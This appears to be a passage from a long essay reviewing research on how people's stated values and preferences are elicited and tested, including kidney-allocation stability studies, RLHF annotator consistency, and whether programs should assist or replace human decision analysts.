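Reflection can change even values that people describe as absolute. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied people who said, for example, that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. When asked to think of counterexamples, people weakened some of these values. A program that took such a statement literally would reject any plan that harmed the forest even slightly, which some of these people might not want. But a person can also give up a sincere commitment under questioning just because they ran out of replies, without having thought of a case in which they would accept the loss.

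The job seeker answered £50,000 at first and £47,500 after talking to the analyst, and may have constructed both answers on the spot. The second was better because by then the job seeker knew what it covered.

### The same patients, ten times

People's preferences about bets and keyboards may be a poor guide to values they take more seriously. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answer to a moral question when asked it again. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants read about 60 pairs of kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the positions of the patients and the order of the facts shuffled to make the pairs less recognisable.

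In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse, and each repeated pair appeared twice per session. Three of the pairs were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second ten, and the first was better off or equal on every other fact. People gave their own most common answer to the easy pairs at least 99% of the time.

The other three pairs were hard. In one, the first patient would gain five more years of life and had an extra elderly relative to support, while the second had waited two years longer and would be able to work more. On these pairs, people departed from their own most common answer 12–14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Most surveys used to train AI systems include each question only once. If a question were repeated, someone who departs at random from their usual answer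 14% of the time would give two different answers in about 24% of cases.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. On the hard pairs, people took longer over the unusual answers than the usual ones, for example an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. They also had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They changed their answers most often when the weights fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. Some people may have been indifferent and picked either patient. Indifference would be a stable preference, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would care which one got the kidney.

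The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. This small gap understates how much more people agreed with themselves than with others, because each single-session model learned from only about 60 answers, while the models of different people used all their sessions and were less affected by chance. Even for simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, models of separate sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

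Much of the same team then ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which analysed answers from 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and their answers were less stable when a pair involved more trade-offs. This supports the earlier result, but the participants were again members of the public making imaginary decisions about kidneys, and doctors or patients might answer differently.

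Keswani and colleagues also found that models of the same person agreed slightly less when more time had passed between the sessions (correlation −0.12). Random slips alone wouldn't produce that, so some people were probably changing how they decided.

People with the most stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, or may have worked out which facts mattered to them. An AI system should learn from the first session if they were tired, and from the last if they had worked out what mattered. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons.

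The choice of session matters most for the least stable people, who kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. Models trained on these people's own answers had error rates 16 percentage points higher than models of the most stable people. The researchers trained such models on four sessions, and the predictions from three of those sessions also got worse over time.

These results fit Fischhoff's middle positions best. People brought stable views to the task, but those views weren't precise enough to settle the hard cases. Almost everyone had a firm answer to the easy pairs, and individuals differed from one another in lasting ways. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which used preferences collected over two weeks, reports that models of individuals predicted choices better than models of groups.

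### Training people to answer as the algorithm assumes

When people's answers don't fit a response model, researchers usually look for a more realistic model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead tried changing how people answer, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

The researchers taught their participants how a driving game was scored, then asked them to compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. In a simple version, each move loses one point, a coin earns one and reaching the destination earns 50. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the destination, and each clip shows three moves. In clip 1, it drives straight towards the destination and scores −3. In clip 2, it drives the other way, picks up two coins and scores −1.

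One response model, called partial return, assumes that people compare the points scored within the clips, so it predicts that they will prefer clip 2. Another, called regret, assumes that they compare how many points the driving in each clip gives up relative to the best possible route. Clip 1 gives up none, while clip 2 gives up four because the vehicle ends nine moves from the destination after collecting only two coins. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer clip 1. If somebody who judges by regret picks clip 1, an algorithm that assumes partial return may infer that the person dislikes coins.

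Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one model or the other. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the wording of the question:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display on the screen | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
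| Training in the same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, followed by a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret, they asked which one reflected "better decision-making". In another version of the game, tunnels moved the vehicle to random places. There, a question designed to encourage a third response model shifted people significantly towards regret, so designers evidently can't always predict what a change of wording will do.

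The groups in the training and wording experiments were very small. The statistical tests also compared individual answers instead of people, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results more than the tests allow for.

The algorithm usually learned better from people the researchers had influenced, meaning that the rewards it inferred more often led to nearly perfect driving. The one clear exception was people trained to use partial return in the original game. They followed that model closely, but the algorithm learned worse from their answers than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the partial return model, which can make different sets of rewards hard to tell apart.

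### Better measurement or a different value

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying rewards. This is a reasonable description of their game, because the participants had learned the scoring beforehand. There was therefore a value to measure, and the researchers could check what the algorithm recovered. The participants' training resembles the exercise in which Anderson and Clemen's clients apply a given price for each minute of flying time.

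The effect of the display is harder to interpret. Nobody told participants to use the numbers on the screen, but their choices shifted towards those numbers. They may have wanted to avoid the arithmetic or assumed that the numbers showed the right answer. Showing some people false numbers would have helped to separate these explanations. Outside an experiment, the designer wouldn't know the person's rewards and would have no correct number to display.

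With real preferences, there may also be no settled value behind the answer. An annotator might compare two replies to a pupil's maths question, one giving the solution and the other a hint. They would choose the solution if asked "Which has better immediate outcomes?" and the hint if asked "Which reflects better teaching?" An annotator who knows how much quick help matters compared with learning can answer both questions truthfully, and an algorithm that accounts for which question was asked can learn from both answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers for this reason. They give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is a poor decision.

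An annotator who hasn't decided how much quick help matters can't report a weight for it. If the developer asks only about immediate outcomes, the trained system will hand out solutions. The records will show that the annotators preferred them, even though the wording of the questions partly created that preference.

Clarifying what a question means is therefore much safer than telling people what to count. Telling the job seeker that "90 minutes" means the total for the day corrects a misunderstanding and leaves the person free to decide how bad 90 minutes is. Training the same person to judge jobs only by pay and travel would also make the answers more consistent and easier for an additive model to fit, but only because the person would have learned to leave the sick mother out of the decision.

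## How to test an elicited value without a known right answer

Nobody can look up a job seeker's real salary weight and compare it with the 0.6 that came out of an interview. Researchers have to test an elicited value indirectly, by comparing it with other things the person says or does. They mostly use five tests, and a wrong value can pass any of them:

| Test | With the British job seeker | What can pass although it is wrong |
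|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Ask again next week what an extra hour of travel is worth | A question the person misreads the same way both times |
| Rewording | Ask the same thing in other words, or list the jobs in another order | An influence that both wordings share |
| Agreement between methods | Compare swing weights with the weights from a trade-off | Two methods with the same bias |
| Prediction of choices | Use the weights to predict choices between other jobs | Weights that rarely change a choice, or that reproduce a bias in the choices |
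| Endorsement on reflection | Show the person the result and the reasons for it, and ask whether they stand by it | An answer that the interviewer talked the person into |

A person can also fail a test without having given a wrong answer. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs may pick a different one each week, and someone who has moved house has a good reason to value travel differently. So a failed test needs an explanation before anyone discards the answer.

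### Checking whether answers fit together

An interviewer can learn more from a single session by asking questions whose answers should agree arithmetically. *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility* (Baron, Wu and colleagues, 2001) describes such a test for judgements about illness. Suppose A, B and C are medical conditions. Someone says that curing 20 people of B does as much good as curing 10 of A, so B is half as bad as A. They also say that curing 30 people of C does as much good as curing 10 of B, so C is a third as bad as B. That makes C a sixth as bad as A, so the person should also say that curing 60 people of C does as much good as curing 10 of A.

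When Peter Ubel and others asked people such questions in 1996, the direct answers were less extreme than this. For example, an answer of 40 would make C a quarter as bad as A instead of a sixth.

Some researchers thought fairness might explain the inconsistency, because people who want every patient to have an equal chance of treatment may give similar numbers whatever the conditions are. Baron's group tested this by also asking 20 people, mostly students, how many times as bad one condition was as another. That question doesn't involve allocating treatment, so fairness shouldn't affect the answers, but they were still inconsistent. On average, people judged blindness in one eye to be 13.8% as bad as blindness in both, and blindness in both to be 17.4% as bad as being blind and deaf. Multiplied together, these figures imply that blindness in one eye is 2.4% as bad as being blind and deaf,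 but the average direct answer was 10.6%. Baron and colleagues suggest that people start from one condition when they judge another and adjust too little for the difference.

The ratio test shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. A health insurer that used the 10.6% answer would value curing one blind eye more than four times as highly as an insurer that used the 2.4% answer.

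Consistent answers can be wrong too. Someone who exaggerates differences by squaring every ratio would say that 40 Bs equal 10 As, that 90 Cs equal 10 Bs, and that 360 Cs equal 10 As. These answers pass the consistency test perfectly. Someone who gives every ratio upside down could also pass. Five people who answered the questions in writing did consistently answer backwards, and the researchers had to exclude them. In face-to-face interviews, people who made this mistake needed only one correction.

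Showing people their inconsistencies seems to help. In the second experiment, an interviewer pointed out conflicts in the answers of 22 people and asked whether they could make the numbers agree and still give their true opinions. Nearly all were willing to try. Their answers became more consistent, and two methods of asking gave closer results. The average gap between values from ratings and values from trade-offs between patients fell from 0.187 to 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1.

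In a third experiment, with 60 students, checking answers to one kind of question also made answers to another kind more consistent, even under new conditions. The students may only have learned to multiply the ratios. The smaller gap between methods is better evidence that the checks helped people express a judgement they held, but most of the gap remained.

### Different weights, similar predictions

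Predicting choices looks like a stricter test, because a model can plainly get a choice wrong. Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, used it to compare five methods. Seventy people evaluated imaginary college applicants, described by two test scores, a school grade average and a measure of extracurricular activity. The researchers obtained each person's weights in these ways:

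- They inferred weights statistically from overall judgements of 10 or 15 applicants.
- They asked for trade-offs between attributes.
- They had the person compare the attributes in pairs, with more comparisons than the calculation strictly needed.
- They had the person divide 100 points among the attributes.
- They gave every attribute the same weight.

Each person then compared 20 pairs of applicants, saying which applicant was better and by how much. The methods had produced systematically different weights, but on average they predicted these comparisons about equally well. Only equal weighting was clearly worse, so the test could rule it out but couldn't show which of the other four sets of weights was closest to what people valued. Asking people which method they trusted wouldn't necessarily have settled this, since they tended to distrust the methods they found difficult.

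The British job seeker's answers show how different weights can predict equally well. Job A scores higher with a salary weight of 2/3, and job B scores higher with a weight of 0.6. But suppose we draw pairs of jobs at random, with pay spread evenly between £30,000 and £50,000 and commutes spread evenly between 20 and 100 minutes. The two weights then produce different rankings for only about 4% of the pairs. A test with 20 pairs would contain, on average, fewer than one that could distinguish the two weights. A program can look for pairs where the rankings differ, but those are close decisions, on which people's choices are least reliable.

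### Teaching people the answer first

John and von Winterfeldt explain that researchers had relied on agreement between methods because they believed nobody could check a stated utility. The two object that people learn many of their values from instructions at work or from seeing how things turn out. An experimenter can therefore run a known-value experiment, which teaches people a set of values and then tests whether a method recovers them.

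John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, taught nine students to price diamonds:

1. Each student saw 100 diamonds on a screen, one at a time, with ratings from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carat (the weight of the stone).
2. The student guessed each diamond's price, and the computer then displayed the "true" price. This was 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500, plus a random error.
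3. In another room, the student ranked the four attributes by importance. The student then gave them numerical weights, starting with 10 for the least important.
4. The researchers scored the 100 diamonds with the student's weights and with the weights they had taught, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Source of the weights | Median correlation with the taught values |
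|---|---|
| The student's price guesses | 0.97 |
| The student's ranking or numerical weights | 0.94 |
| Carat alone | 0.86 |
| Equal weights | 0.76 |

Someone who ignored everything except carat would have reached a correlation of 0.86, so 0.94 is less impressive than it sounds. The stated weights did recover most of what the students had learned, but three of the nine gave weights that didn't fit their own price guesses. Their guesses showed that they had learned the formula, in which carat counted twice as much as cut, yet all three ranked cut first. John and Edwards wondered whether these students were reporting something they believed about real diamonds.

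John and von Winterfeldt's later experiment added human analysts. Twenty students learned to price diamonds by size and quality. Some learned an additive formula and others a multiplicative one, in which a larger size could add more to the price of a better diamond. A professional analyst and a second-year graduate student then interviewed them without knowing which formula each had learned.

When the analysts asked about differences in price, the answers gave the right kind of interaction for 10 of the 12 students who had learned a multiplicative formula. Additive formulas were harder to recognise. The professional did not clearly do better than the graduate student, but 20 interviews could easily miss a moderate difference.

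These experiments depend on people learning the values properly. John and Edwards taught four other students with diamonds that were usually poor in colour if they were good in clarity, and light if they were well cut. These students didn't reliably improve. The correlation between one student's guesses and the true prices fell from 0.39 in the first 50 diamonds to 0.06 in the last 50. If an interview fails to recover the formula from someone like this, the reason may be that the student never learned it. Unfortunately, weights matter most for options like these, which are good in one way and bad in another.

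### Acting on a company's values

Researchers can avoid the problem of teaching participants a set of values by keeping the values in view. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, asked 80 MBA students to imagine working for a company that sold ski holidays. A bar chart showed how much the company valued each level of five attributes, such as price, the quality of the slopes and the chance of good snow. The most important attribute had 36% of the total weight. The students practised with simple choices and matching questions, and a computer corrected their mistakes. They earned more if their later answers fitted the company's values.

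Each student then did three tasks 18 times each, with the bars still on the screen. They chose the best of three trips, rated single trips from 1 to 9, and matched pairs of trips by filling in a missing level, such as the price that would make both equally good. The researchers worked out which weights best explained the answers and compared them with the bars:

| | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
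| Weight on the most important attribute | 7% too low | 9% too low | 46% too high |
| Weight on the step from the worst level to the middle one | 39% too high | 18% too high | 6% too high |
| Seconds per answer | 19 | 11 | 26 |
| Confidence, from 0 to 100 | 63 | 57 | 43 |

The errors of 6%, 7% and 9% could be due to chance, but the other three are significant. A rise of 46% takes the top attribute from 36% of the total weight to about 53%. If that attribute is price, everything else about the trip will be valued at about half as much money as it should be. An employer who asks staff what a health benefit is worth in dollars could underestimate its value for the same reason, although the relative values of two benefits should still be fairly accurate.

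The missing level always belonged to the most important attribute, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of matching from the effect of importance. But choice and rating gave that attribute slightly too little weight, which makes matching the more likely cause. A second study, with 60 students and more complicated values, found the same pattern. Matching overweighted the matched attribute by 23%, while choices overweighted the worst levels by 30% and ratings by 21%.

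These results make endorsement look like a weak test. The students were most confident about their choices, which had the largest bias towards bad features, and least confident about matching, which best reproduced the steps within each attribute.

The bias in choices could also affect reward models, since annotators usually choose between answers. If people choose between texts as they choose between ski trips, a reward model may penalize an answer's worst feature more than the annotators' own values would justify. Testing the model on held-back choices wouldn't reveal this, because those choices would have the same bias.

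### How far taught values stand in for a person's own

Huber and colleagues divide making a value judgement into three stages: understanding the information, working out the trade-offs, and expressing them in an answer. Their experiment isolates the last stage, because the bars supply the trade-offs. The researchers therefore describe the results as an upper limit on how well people can express values. People who have to work out what they want while they answer will probably do worse.

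People using values they were taught may also make different errors from people using their own. The MBA students' choices didn't show the prominence effect, the extra weight on the most important attribute that Anderson and Clemen tried to reduce through training. Huber and colleagues point out that their students judged five attributes instead of the usual two, acted for someone else, and could see the values throughout. Any of these differences could have removed the bias. A designer who tested a program only with taught values might therefore conclude that it had eliminated a bias that would return with real users.

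Such experiments also leave out the framing of the problem, because participants who have learned a formula for valuing diamonds have no relevant personal circumstances, such as a sick mother, to mention. The experiments can't show whether an interviewer changes people's values, because the experimenter rewards participants for sticking to the values they were given.

We learn more from a failure in a known-value experiment than from a success. A method that can't recover a formula people have just learned is unlikely to do better with values they have never put into words.

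### The same annotator, the same greeting

AI developers seldom have a known answer to compare with, so they must rely on indirect tests. Ghafouri and colleagues, who question whether the answers used in RLHF are preferences at all, used two existing datasets to test whether people's ratings stayed consistent when an item was repeated or reworded. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The researchers chose these datasets partly because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice in the more widely used ones.

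They used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In total, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 pairs (36%) in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all identical. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted these 44 cases into four categories:

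| Category | What probably happened | Example of a reply | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference but had to give a score | A polite greeting | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person formed a judgement from whatever stood out at the time | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the reply or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 | 4 |
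| Genuine preference | The person cared about the matter but hadn't settled on a view | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 1 |

The categories are useful because each needs a different remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would remove non-attitudes from the training data or give them less weight. They would improve the question when preferences are constructed, and correct the task or screen the annotators when responses are artifacts. They would train on genuine preferences while allowing for real disagreement between people.

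### What the counts of inconsistent pairs include

A careful person could reasonably give different scores to the two replies in many of the inconsistent pairs. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM pairs, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. If a chatbot answers a question well once and poorly the next time, the scores should differ. The paper's appendix also counts 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, 55% of them inconsistent, but doesn't explain how this larger pool relates to the 683.

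In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of scores came from only seven pairs of requests. The researchers considered three of those pairs equivalent, and in each of the other four they judged one request more harmful. For example, one person might ask how a school records grades, and another what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Their appendix has about 106 cases in which an annotator scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. Those cases must be among the 240, which include every gap of at least 15 points.

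The paper also gives a stricter, more convincing count, which includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction. That leaves 78 of the 673 pairs, or 11.6%. One annotator scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0. For the three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of the gaps were above 30 points. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how often wording matters in general.

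The researchers acknowledge a different limitation of the 44 classified cases. They picked these cases because the scores differed, so the 57% they call non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. They also relied on their own judgement of the content, classifying all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference anyone might have about them. They then present the strong link between content and category as support for the categories, although they had assigned the categories partly by content.

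Some of these scores may reflect preferences about something other than the reply itself. If people see several replies together, they may give a greeting 100 beside a rude reply and 50 beside a warmer one. The paper doesn't say what else was on the screen or how much time passed between the scores. It does describe PRISM's ratings as overall judgements of full conversations, so the person who gave the same "You're welcome!" reply both 100 and 50 may have found one conversation more helpful than the other. That explanation is less plausible for "Hello", which normally opens a conversation, so that case can still reasonably be read as a non-attitude.

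### Strict annotators can look consistent

The researchers' most striking result, the reversal of 18.6% of majority harm verdicts, came from keeping only the more consistent annotators in PluriHarms. But "consistent" here has nothing to do with repeating an answer. For each annotator, the researchers grouped different requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the scores within a theme / variance expected if the same number of that person's scores were drawn at random

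A low ratio means that the person gives similar scores to everything in a theme. That may come from a firm view, but it may also come from the top of the scale. Suppose two annotators each score five requests about cruelty to animals, ranging from teasing to torture, and five harmless requests:

| | Cruel requests | Harmless requests | Inconsistency ratio for cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | 0 |
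| Lenient annotator | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | About 0.14 |

The lenient annotator distinguished teasing from torture and gets a worse ratio as a result. The strict annotator may see the same difference but can't express it because the scale stops at 100. Dividing by each person's own variance corrects for people who use only a small part of the scale, but it doesn't solve this problem.

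In the real data, the half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. That may be true, but some of this relationship could come from the scale. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half of the 13.2 points.

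The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict. Drawing the five from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. The simulation should also have compared these results with draws from a random half, since some verdicts near the dividing line would change whichever half the researchers removed.

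### Consistent people who mean different things

Even a perfect measure of consistency would not detect that people understand the question differently. Three annotators might be asked which reply is most helpful to a parent whose child has a fever. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and prefers the reply that lists warning signs. Another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and prefers the most reassuring reply. The third takes it to mean practical and prefers the reply that says whom to call. Each may choose the same reply every time, however the question is worded and whatever order the replies are shown in.

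Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question doesn't measure the same thing in everyone. If the three annotators want different things from an AI system, the developer could train it to adapt to each user. If they would all want the parent to have the warning signs first, and differ only over what "helpful" means, the developer should rewrite the instructions. Blair and colleagues' participants had varied ideas of "respectful" behaviour, but they could have differed either in what they wanted or only in what they took the word to mean.

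Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criterion and checking for differential item functioning, which means that people from different groups answer one question differently even though their other answers suggest they are alike. A simpler experiment would give half the annotators a definition of "helpful". If they then disagreed less than the other half, some of the original disagreement was about what the word meant. But the definition might also have told them what to value, so the researchers would still need to ask whether people accepted it.

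### Whether the tests improve training

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections to their argument:

- **Inattention.** Careless annotators could explain the inconsistencies. The researchers reply that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording.
- **Better statistics.** A more detailed response model could allow for unreliable people and difficult questions. The researchers agree, but argue that treating everything as noise hides the difference between an answer with no information and an answer that depends on the wording.
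- **Averaging.** Errors may cancel out across many annotators. The researchers reply that this works only for random errors.
- **Cost.** Repeating every question would be expensive. The researchers suggest repeating a small sample.

The reply about averaging is strong because people who misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way all push the average in the same direction. The reply about cost is also strong, since even a few repeated questions would provide information that most datasets lack. The reply about inattention is weaker because someone can pass an attention check and still click through a dull greeting. Removing a few bad annotators may also be hard, as the researchers found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio.

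They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across RLHF datasets or how much they affect the finished models. They also haven't shown that removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. This is hard to test, since consistent annotators are predictable and a reward model trained on them will probably predict them well for that reason alone. A fairer experiment would first teach annotators a standard, as John and Edwards taught the price of diamonds, and then measure which reward model came closer to that standard.

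## Whether machines should assist or replace the analyst

Existing experiments don't show whether a program or an analyst identifies people's values more accurately, so anyone choosing between them must rely partly on arguments. Those arguments are easier to judge when their premises are written out.

### The argument for replacement

1. Expert interviews can't reach most people or most decisions.
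2. A program treats everyone alike.
3. Designers can specify everything the analyst does.
4. So a program can do the analyst's work.

The evidence on how widely people use decision analysis comes mostly from practitioners' experience. Keeney (2004), in *Making Better Decision Makers*, estimated that of 10,000 typical decisions, 1,000 deserve careful thought, 40 get systematic thought, and 6 are resolved with the quantitative methods specific to decision analysis. Brown (2012), in *Decision theory as an aid to private choice*, looked back on some 50 years of practice and found very few reported uses in private decisions. He also mentions a rule of thumb, attributed to Ronald Howard, that improving a decision is worth about 1% of what is at stake. If the wrong job would cost someone £2,000 a year for five years, improving the decision would be worth about £100, which buys little of an expert's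 time.

Keeney agreed that analysts never will, and never should, attend to all 1,000 decisions, but his remedy was to train people to decide better. He thought 750 of the decisions needed only clear thinking. He estimated that 30 of the 40 that got systematic thought were resolved before anyone quantified anything, because people had clarified the problem or their objectives, or had found a better alternative. A program that only elicits weights would not help with those 30.

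But training also has a poor record. Keeney observes that hundreds of thousands of graduate students had taken a course in the subject, but very few had gone on to formally analyse an important problem of their own. A program would at least be available when the decision came up. This is a good reason to offer a program to people who would otherwise have no help, but not to replace the analyst for people who can afford one.

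A program treats every respondent the same, which is an advantage over a team like the one in the Chinese health survey, where one interviewer's respondents contradicted themselves far more than average. But a program can also make the same mistake with everyone. If it doesn't specify whether "90 minutes" means each way, every user has to guess. A program may also change during a study. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI interview?* that companies update commercial language models without announcement, so two halves of a sample may be interviewed by different versions. They ran their own model to avoid this, but on the first day it repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages.

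Defenders of automation can reply that the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system for everyone interviewed afterwards. A fault that affects every interview is also easy to correct in all later ones, provided somebody is checking for it.

The conclusion depends most on the claim that designers can specify the analyst's functions. Besides calculating and asking questions, programs now do some of the structuring. *LAMDA* (short for "large language model as decision analyst") describes a system that turns text into an influence diagram, a chart of how a decision's choices, uncertainties and values affect one another. Its developers applied it to disease control experts' discussions of an imaginary pandemic but still expect people to review and refine the diagrams.

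Some of an analyst's skills are much harder to write down. One of Phillips's ten principles for working with clients concerns timing. Asking "Have you thought about…?" can help a client who is ready for a suggestion, but if the analyst asks too early, the client may start to depend on the analyst. The analyst has to judge by listening whether the client is ready. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared when human experts and language models would step into online discussions, and found that the experts were cautious while the models intervened too often and inconsistently.

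Language models have also produced flawed lists of objectives. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, found that most of the objectives the models proposed were reasonable individually, but that the lists repeated some objectives, included inessential ones and left out important ones. They compared the lists with professional analysts' objectives from six earlier studies, according to *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, a summary by INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal. Repetition is a serious fault if people then weight the objectives, because overlapping ones can get too much weight. *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested chatbots on DEX, a method for comparing options on several criteria. The chatbots helped to collect and structure the criteria but sometimes made mistakes in carrying out the method,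 so the researchers propose starting with a chatbot and finishing in specialised software.

Newer language models may write better lists than those in Simon and Siebert's study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. They may also learn when to intervene from examples instead of explicit rules, but the people who label the examples must still decide which interventions were good, and so supply part of the specification. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* reports that experts may disagree because they focus on different parts of a discussion, and that the usual definitions of an intervention may limit how well any program can predict one.

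Even if a program performed every function on the list, it could miss what matters most to the client. In 1961 Brown advised the vice-president for Europe of the toolmaker Stanley Tools to put a new regional headquarters in southern Germany. His model used only the economic criteria that the vice-president had specified. The vice-president chose Geneva instead, because it had an international school for his children. The case shows that a client's stated criteria can be incomplete and that a human analyst can fail to notice. A fair test would compare a program with real analysts, or with no help at all where people can't get an analyst. The premises give good reasons to build such programs, but they don't show that any existing program does the job as well as an analyst.

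### The argument for assistance

1. Asking partly forms the answer.
2. No outside standard shows when this has gone wrong.
3. Someone must therefore judge the process and answer for it.
4. So a person should stay in charge.

In the kidney experiments, participants almost always gave the same answer when one patient had a clear advantage, but their answers were much less stable when the decision was close. The stable answers support the objection that many values are too firm for a question to change, but people mostly need help with close decisions.

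A question that helps form the answer isn't necessarily a problem either. Brown thinks an ideal choice requires only that values exist at the moment of choosing, even if the person has just constructed them. If he is right, we should worry mainly when another reasonable way of asking would have led to a different decision.

Researchers have partial outside standards for checking elicited values, such as experiments in which the values are already known and questions repeated in different words. These catch some errors without relying on anyone's judgement, but they can't show which answer to act on when a person's answers conflict.

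Human analysts influence answers too, so the first two premises also count against them. Phillips warns that everything an analyst does affects the client, even staying silent. He describes helping a healthcare company compare imaging agents, which make magnetic resonance scans clearer. The company's experts couldn't agree on weights for eight criteria because the weights depended on the patient. They agreed after Phillips asked them to imagine a typical patient.

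Phillips was ready to stop there, but the experts objected that the model wouldn't fit all, or perhaps even some, of their patients. He eventually realised that he had taken the idea of an average patient from his work with drug regulators, who approve drugs for whole populations. The experts then described eight types of patient and agreed on separate weights for each. A human analyst had caused the error, and it was found because the clients could challenge the result.

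Phillips also says that the client owns both the problem and the solution, so even in a traditional analysis the client answers for the decision, not the interviewer. The argument for assistance therefore supports human audit of the process and the right of the person whose values are elicited to revise the result, but it doesn't go as far as requiring a human interviewer.

An auditor could read transcripts, compare the answers to different wordings and interview some of the users again. Checking only the cases where the program is unsure would save effort. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence, and did better at checking facts than with either alone. But facts have right answers, so researchers could see whether the AI was more accurate when it was more confident. A program that has misread someone's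 values may still be very confident, so the auditor should also check a random sample of the cases that looked certain.

An audit may still miss something the person never mentioned, such as a sick mother. The right to revise deals with such omissions better, but only if the person can see what the result is based on and a correction changes the record. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card was free to object, but her correction never changed the card. A human interviewer has the clearest advantage with people who are too frightened, confused or deferential to use this right.

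Another safeguard is to limit what the program may contribute. Alsobay et al. (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had a language model help groups through a discussion but didn't let it recommend an option, so that the groups would feel the decision was theirs. They warn that having the model point out critical trade-offs might improve the use of information but could also introduce bias and make people rely on it too much. The job seeker may need help with those trade-offs, though, and a strict limit would rule it out.

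### Standards instead of preferences

Both arguments assume that the aim is to find out a person's preferences and act on them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this is the wrong target for AI systems with broad uses. They argue that constructed preferences are only evidence of the values, norms and reasons behind them. Sometimes a person has no preference to find. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, which a pair of utility scores can't represent.

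Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow normative standards, meaning standards for how it ought to behave, that suit its role. For a self-driving car, these include the rules of the road. For a general assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who:

- doesn't claim to be certain what the person wants, or assume that a preference in one context applies in another
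- helps the person make an informed choice between options that are hard to compare, without pretending to know which is best
- respects the values behind a request, and lets them change without manipulating them
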